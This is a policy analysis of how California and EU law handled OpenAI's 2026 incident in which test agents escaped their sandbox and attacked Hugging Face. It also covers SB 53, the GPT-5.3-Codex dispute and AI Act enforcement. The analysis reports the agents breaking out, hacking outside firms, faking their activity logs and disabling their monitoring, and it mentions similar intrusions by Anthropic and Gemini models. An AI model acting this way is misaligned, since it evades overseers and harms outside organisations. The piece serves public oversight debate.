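In early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He already had some influence over the company. He had helped to clear its corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena for information. The inquiry had grown to cover multiple "incidents", according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

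California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which the state can use against conduct that endangers the community. Neither law was written for AI. The state's rule on reporting AI incidents appears not to have covered the break-in, because nobody died or was hurt.

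The suit makes a separate accusation under each of the two laws. The nuisance claim is that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. Bonta argues that the attack "was entirely foreseeable", according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). The warnings in May, June and early July, which OpenAI described in its own report, are strong evidence for his argument.

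The unfair competition claim is about what OpenAI told people. Bonta objects to the company's assurances that it:

- had appropriate safeguards in place throughout the development of its products
- monitored its models robustly and kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight
- ran the tests in sandboxes secure enough to stop models from getting out and causing damage

Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not in fact follow its own internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He accuses the company of false reporting, not late reporting. In the complaint's introduction, he does not object to the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's.

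OpenAI has since confirmed some of the facts behind this claim. In August it acknowledged that its reasoning monitors did not run on the tests in question and that it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests. But it maintains that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped by exploiting flaws nobody knew about. The strength of the claim therefore depends largely on the exact wording and dates of OpenAI's earlier assurances. It would have been false for OpenAI to say that it monitors all of its tests, but true, though incomplete, to say that it monitors its models. Any assurance it gave about the sandboxes after 5 July would be especially hard to defend, because by then its responders knew that agents had taken over a service inside the test environment.

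The lawsuit also revealed that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the other cases in the complaint, including those involving RubyGems, a repository of software code, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. OpenAI had also warned dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems. The state alleges that in some cases agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

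Most of the 80 cases may have been minor, since losing control of an agent could mean anything from an agent looking up an answer on a forbidden website to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. When OpenAI referred to "a small number of cases" in July, it was describing only accounts on outside services, and its review had just begun. Even so, 80 is very different from the impression that phrase gave.

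Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so. He described its technical report, the independent report and its stronger safeguards as parts of "an extensive and transparent effort". He also complained that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had identified.

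That last argument is partly valid as a complaint about fairness, but it is a poor answer to the charge that OpenAI misled the public. OpenAI could still have made untrue promises about its own tests even if other companies have the same problem. The reply about transparency is stronger for the Hugging Face incident than for the others, because OpenAI has published far more about that attack than the public usually learns about a security failure. A state investigator with legal powers says he cannot get a full list of the other incidents.

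Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, make it give up profits from the practices he objects to, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The court-ordered changes would matter much more than the penalties. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, although the state may count violations differently.

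The case may also affect how much companies voluntarily disclose. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report about agents disabling their monitoring as evidence against the company, along with a November research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Wan and colleagues had pointed to this legal risk of publishing bad results, and here it materialised within weeks. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should publish less. The state can counter that incentive only by making silence riskier than disclosure, so its complaint about the missing incidents may matter more than its complaint about the one everybody knows about.

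## California's transparency law for frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It was written for companies like OpenAI and was already law when the state's attorney general sued over the Hugging Face attack, but his suit relies on two much older laws. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 leaves out the yearly outside audits and kill switch that the earlier bill would have required, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It turns several of the voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 into legal obligations, but some of the most useful information goes only to the state.

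### Which companies it covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip doing a quadrillion calculations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can exceed the threshold by training an existing model further.

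Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the financial penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have to publish a basic report on the model, but the state could not fine the company under SB 53 for failing to do so.

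Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is over the threshold, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others keep their training compute secret. California's Department of Technology has to recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027, and it must consider whether people outside a company can check them.

### What becomes public and what goes only to the state

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline | Who gets the information |
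|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish major changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Public |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | By the time of deployment | Public |
| Include summaries of risk assessments and their results in that report | Large developers | By the time of deployment | Public |
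| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | State only |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | State only |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

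The framework must explain how the company deals with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, but it must comply with them.

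In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on the test, saying the threshold did not apply to coding models, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI risked only embarrassment at the time, but under SB 53 the attorney general could take a similar case to court.

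Developers must publish the transparency report by the time they deploy a model. A developer has deployed a model once it makes the model available to a third party for use, with no exception for previews or expensive subscriptions. If deep research and Grok 4 had come out under this law and their models had been over the compute threshold, OpenAI's 23-day delay and xAI's delay of up to 42 days in 2025 would both have been violations. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information, including the model's intended uses and, for large developers, how much outside evaluators took part in the risk assessments.

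Two parts of the definition are open to dispute. The first is that access mainly for developing or evaluating a model does not count as deployment. Many of Anthropic's Glasswing partners had Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic published the model's system card. Whether the card was due when they got access depends on whether they were mainly evaluating the model or using it to protect their software, and they may well have been doing both.

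The other is that large developers decide for themselves, in their frameworks, how much a model must change before it needs a new report. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety evaluations applied, and later added that it had run some extra ones. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, in which case the public was using that model before its card came out. Google has not confirmed this, and it can't be verified without Google's own records.

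Companies send their internal-use summaries and incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles disasters such as earthquakes and fires. Both are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot use it to obtain them. From 2027, the office must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymizes the incident details. The legislature kept the documents secret on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an unrepaired flaw, but a weak reason to withhold the fact that a company has reported an incident.

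A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company would now find it harder to defend a blanket explanation, like the one in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, for omitting information from a required document. However, the law does not require companies to disclose a model's size or training data.

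SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

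### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came within six weeks. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was not sure the model was that capable, but could not rule it out. On 10 February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards its own framework required.

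OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists requirements for models rated "High" in cybersecurity, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for any "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model inside the company. These safeguards are meant to stop a misaligned model from, for instance, sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

The column beside it describes the risks of such a model. One is that the model might get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring if it also has a "Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

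The Midas Project reads the requirement literally and argues that OpenAI needed the safeguards before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely because the model had a "High" rating. OpenAI reads the two columns together and says the safeguards address a risk that arises only when a model also has long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

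The Midas Project's reading is more natural. The requirement already contains one condition, large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI could easily have added a second. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, thought the text "doesn't look ambiguous". A forum post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written before anyone had a stake in the answer, summarised the rule much as the Midas Project later did, though it added the word "probably".

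OpenAI's position has some support in the framework's appendix, which allows the company to satisfy the requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. Autonomy therefore matters on either reading. But the appendix calls for tests of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust ones and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The card also includes some contrary evidence from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found that the model was still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

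OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. So the company has more or less admitted falling short of the standard and disputes only whether it applied. A good-faith defence might not help it much, because that exemption covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework.

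OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It does not appear to have announced any finding since, so nobody knows how a court would interpret an ambiguous promise in a company's framework.

The question came up again after the attack on Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that those models had worked independently for days, and asked where the safeguards were now. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) also quoted several experts who thought the models had reached the "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The models' behaviour means that OpenAI could no longer use the defence it had used in February, but it does not show that OpenAI was wrong about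 GPT-5.3-Codex, because these were different and more capable models.

### Separate frameworks for the law

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its official framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains in place as an account of the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. It is unclear which document had official status in February, although in its reported replies OpenAI did not object that the Midas Project was citing the wrong one.

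The new document defines its top level of hacking ability in almost the same words as the older framework's "Critical" level. The older framework requires a halt to development at that level. In the new document, OpenAI promises more generally to apply "appropriate" safeguards and not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken this promise than that it had failed to halt development.

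Anthropic had done something similar before the law took effect. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), dated 19 December, introduced a new framework for legal purposes and kept the older, better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. Gallagher complains that the legal document is much thinner and sets out levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 did not prevent this because the commitment was in the voluntary policy.

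Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it thought the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition increased. The law makes this harder for commitments in the official framework, since a company must publish and justify any major change. But because a company can be penalized for breaking a strict promise in the framework and risks very little by making a vague one, companies predictably put their strictest promises elsewhere.

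How far readers can rely on a company's promises therefore depends partly on whether the document containing them is legally binding. The law still applies in part to voluntary documents, because its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. A company could probably break the law by claiming to follow its voluntary policy when it knew it was not.

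There is a reasonable defence of leaving the details to companies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards. Gallagher partly agrees, but she suggests that an independent expert body, rather than companies, should write them. The government would oversee this body, as it does the one that sets American accounting rules.

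### Why the Hugging Face attack was not reportable

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state legislative hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. An event is a critical safety incident under the law if it meets any one of four definitions.

| Type of incident | How the Hugging Face attack compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | Not met: nobody was hurt |
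| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not met: the models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Not met: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Debatable |

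The state's answer is least convincing on the fourth type, the only one that requires no actual harm. According to Mission Local, the independent investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

The law's exception for tests covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exception when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The same article notes that OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the sandbox. It would stretch the exception a long way to apply it on the grounds that a model with reduced safeguards and instructions to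 attack computers is bound to attack the ones around it.

The state has a better argument about the last condition, that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test. But a model that can escape, hide its activity and break into another company might do far more damage with a different goal. In his reported remarks, Snow didn't explain how his office weighed these points. He spoke 16 days before the independent report came out, so the strongest evidence of deception was not yet public. The state should reconsider the question in light of that evidence, if it hasn't already.

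The office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is sensible, since an office flooded with trivial reports would miss the important ones. But an autonomous attack on another company is not trivial, and three of the four definitions would exclude even a much larger attack if it hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage. Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that were disclosed later.

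Even under a wider definition, OpenAI's report to the state would have been confidential, so it would not have informed the public. The company would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to file the report, but it announced the attack one day after identifying its agents. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches. A reporting duty would have been more useful for the less publicised incidents at other organisations, because the state could have compared OpenAI's private reports with what it told everyone else.

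Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, but he is not a neutral judge, since he wrote the bill and was running for Congress when he said so. Calvin claims more modestly that with SB 1047, California could have started setting up mandatory audits earlier. A thorough auditor might have asked why OpenAI had not extended its monitoring to its hacking tests.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

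On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53. It had supported the bill only after Newsom signed it, and had lobbied hard against SB 1047. OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another organisation's security and compromising its confidential information. It also proposed stronger protections, throughout development, against models circumventing a company's internal security. These proposals match what went wrong in July quite closely, since OpenAI had not been running its automated monitors on the hacking tests. None of the reported proposals would make incident reports public.

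Some people suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive for requesting more regulation. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer competitors. He also accepted that the new rules might be necessary. OpenAI had used much the same argument against state regulation a year earlier, when it wrote to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot".

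The suspicion is reasonable, but the current thresholds weaken it. Few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations, and fewer still have $500 million in revenue. If the new duties applied only to large developers, they would fall mainly on companies such as Google, Anthropic and Meta, which can pay for monitoring. The argument about a moat would be much stronger if California lowered the thresholds or applied the duties to all frontier developers. A good policy can also benefit the company proposing it, so legislators would do better to examine the thresholds than OpenAI's motives.

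Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. He also found it "a little funny" that OpenAI was talking about its support for SB 53, given how it had behaved while the legislature was considering the bill.

The legislative session was nearly over by then, and it was unclear whether there was time to amend the law. In September, Newsom instead ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, LAist, 2026). On 18 November, his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). Mandatory standards would go well beyond SB 53, which lets companies choose their own.

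### Trust without much verification

SB 53 is based on the "trust but verify" approach recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, but may act too late if they wait for proof of danger. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules later. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims.

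SB 53 protects employees who report violations, but it doesn't require audits or provide for routine inspections. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, for example, a watchdog noticed the problem by comparing two public documents, which it could do only because OpenAI had been candid in its system card.

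Even legislators have trouble judging how well the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Seven months after the law took effect, the chair of the responsible committee should have been able to find out.

Singer and colleagues think the state's early decisions on implementation will shape how it manages AI risks for years. Open questions include which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They call SB 53 a "critical first step", and want California to build up independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In November they still listed incident reporting as needing work, which suggests that the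 gap exposed in July remained.

Three contributors to the study have since joined organisations with a stake in its conclusions, and the study discloses all three moves. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the study, at OpenAI. These moves are a reason to read the recommendations with some care, though they also reflect how few people have the expertise to do this work.

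### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York and Illinois have passed their own versions of California's law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The differences between the laws could still matter a good deal.

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, but does not protect whistleblowers. Illinois requires independent verification of key disclosures, which critics see as the biggest gap in California's law. A company that operates in all three states might have to get its disclosures verified because of Illinois and report incidents quickly because of New York, as long as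 the incidents meet each state's definition.

OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for this process, in which states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard. Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, written by the company's chief global affairs officer, urged states to keep to a few core elements and warned against "policy creep". It was published on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in. Five weeks later OpenAI was asking California to add new duties. The two positions are compatible if other states copy the additions, but the episode shows the downside of discouraging states from experimenting. Illinois's requirement for independent verification, which Lehane praised, was also an addition to California's model.

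Congress could pre-empt (override) all three laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt state AI laws, and Gallagher notes that it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place. Lehane expressed support for many parts of a federal proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In August The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked, and the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

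Companies have a fair argument for a single national law. Differing state definitions and deadlines cost money to follow, and federal agencies have access to classified information that a state emergency office lacks. SB 53 partly allows for federal oversight by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's.

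The timing of federal pre-emption matters more than whether the rules are state or federal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed federal framework, warns that pre-emption could take effect at once, while the testing methods and qualified assessors the new system needs would take years to develop. In the meantime, companies could be free of the state duties with no working federal system in place.

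## The European Union's reports to a regulator

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies report most of what they know about their models' dangers to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and have to publish much less. California's SB 53 also keeps incident reports confidential, but it requires a public report whenever a company deploys a new frontier model.

### Who reports, and what the AI Office receives

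The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, estimates that roughly 5 to 15 providers worldwide exceed the threshold.

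The Act describes these duties in general terms. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Companies can choose to sign the code as a way of showing that they comply.

| Information | When the AI Office gets it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days of the company confirming it, which must happen at least two weeks before launch | A summary, in some cases |
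| Model report | By launch, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report | A summary, in some cases |
| Serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days of the company becoming aware of it, depending on the harm | Nothing |

The model report is the nearest equivalent to a system card. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, the company identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks and describes its safeguards. It also explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Pistillo quotes two further requirements that few system cards would satisfy. A company must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing or overseeing other models. It must also outline the techniques and resources it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. No company would willingly show its rivals such a plan, so a regulator can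 probably get it only by promising confidentiality.

The framework also contains information that companies rarely publish. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached, and explain why. At least once a year, they must check whether they have followed their own framework and record any lapses. However, a yearly self-assessment might not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because a company that reads an ambiguous rule in its own favour will not record a lapse.

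The public sees little of this information. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they leave out commercially sensitive details. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as one they have already fully assessed, or safer. OpenAI gave much the same reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. The Code sets no deadline for the public summaries, so a company could meet every deadline for the AI Office and still leave its customers waiting months for a summary.

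The Act requires more openness about training data than California does. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it, whether or not the model poses a systemic risk. Many companies have so far given only cursory information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

### Serious incidents

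The Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted by the law firm act legal in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

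Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to report. Signatories also have to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice a problem. OpenAI's failure to run its automated monitors on its hacking tests illustrates why keeping records in advance matters.

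In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the AI Act, unlike SB 53, required the attack on Hugging Face to be reported, but may not require reports of future incidents. They note that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, nevertheless complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts could be true. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July and published its statement the next day. If the five-day limit applied, the company could have notified the AI Office as late as 25 July and still been on time. Confidential reporting therefore doesn't guarantee that the regulator learns of an incident before the public does.

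### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. The list also lacks the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

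A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. It has not committed to the Code's deadlines or its format for the model report, but it must convince the AI Office that its own approach is adequate. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This is a sensible incentive to sign, as long as the AI Office still checks what signatories tell it.

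### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. The EU had postponed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems as December 2027 and August 2028.

The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to fix a problem and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described this change as the end of the grace period. For the largest companies, the maximum fine is far above SB 53's $1 million per violation.

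The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them, but did not say which. The Commission asked how these companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and failure to answer that one can lead to a fine.

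In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission later asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

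The Commission has had to press for these details, much as California's attorney general did. This suggests that requiring companies to report incidents does not guarantee a regulator a complete list, because the companies and the regulator may disagree about which incidents count.

The Commission does not appear to have gone beyond requests by early December. Four months is too short a period to judge whether enforcement is weak, but the AI Office has limited means to check companies' answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to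 verify claims about computing power and test results.

This weakness matters more in the European system because model reports are confidential. An outsider can spot a contradiction in a public system card, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Only the AI Office and the people it consults can check a model report this way, although the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

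### Does the Act cover models that stay inside the company?

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act does not explicitly mention the internal use of frontier models, and lawyers disagree about whether it applies to a model that a company never releases.

The text of the AI Act supports the argument that it does not apply to models a company uses only internally. The Act covers general-purpose models that a company places "on the market", and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Recital 97, part of the explanatory preamble, adds that the duties should not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil concludes that models in purely internal use are generally outside the Act.

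Pistillo reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, relying on the Act's distinction between a model and a system. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do things. The Act applies to a system once a company puts it into service, which by definition includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". Under another passage of Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

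A model needs tools and access to a company's computers before it can write code or run experiments, so on this reading nearly every model that does useful work inside a company is covered. Pistillo adds that the alternative reading would be perverse, because the Act would apply to a company's modest internal systems but not to those containing its most powerful models. The Commission's guidelines also support his reading, since they list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

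Pistillo accepts two exceptions. The first is for AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The Act does not define this, so he borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which separates small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions from research aimed at developing or producing a product. By analogy, a model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps build the company's next product would not. The analogy is helpful but imprecise, because chemicals law limits scientific research to less than one tonne of a substance a year, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

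The second exception, for research and testing before a company puts a model to use, could matter a great deal. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) questions whether the Act covers the unreleased research model behind much of the Hugging Face attack. The model might fall outside the Act, even on Pistillo's reading, if OpenAI had only ever tested it, but the case for coverage would be much stronger if staff were also using it for their work. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from testing. The problem also extends to Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

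Pistillo has the better argument about models that write the code for a company's products, because that work seems essential to providing them. His argument is weaker for a model used only by staff in California. The Act could then apply only through some connection with Europe, such as European staff using the model's output.

The dispute matters less for models that a company eventually sells, because the Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout development. Pistillo cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. If a company never sells a model, the AI Office might receive no model report for it.

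### Do European rules delay releases?

Companies often warn that regulation will delay their product releases in Europe. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined this in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. GovAI collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared their EU and UK release dates with those in the United States. It then used public sources to judge the most likely main reason for each delay or missing release.

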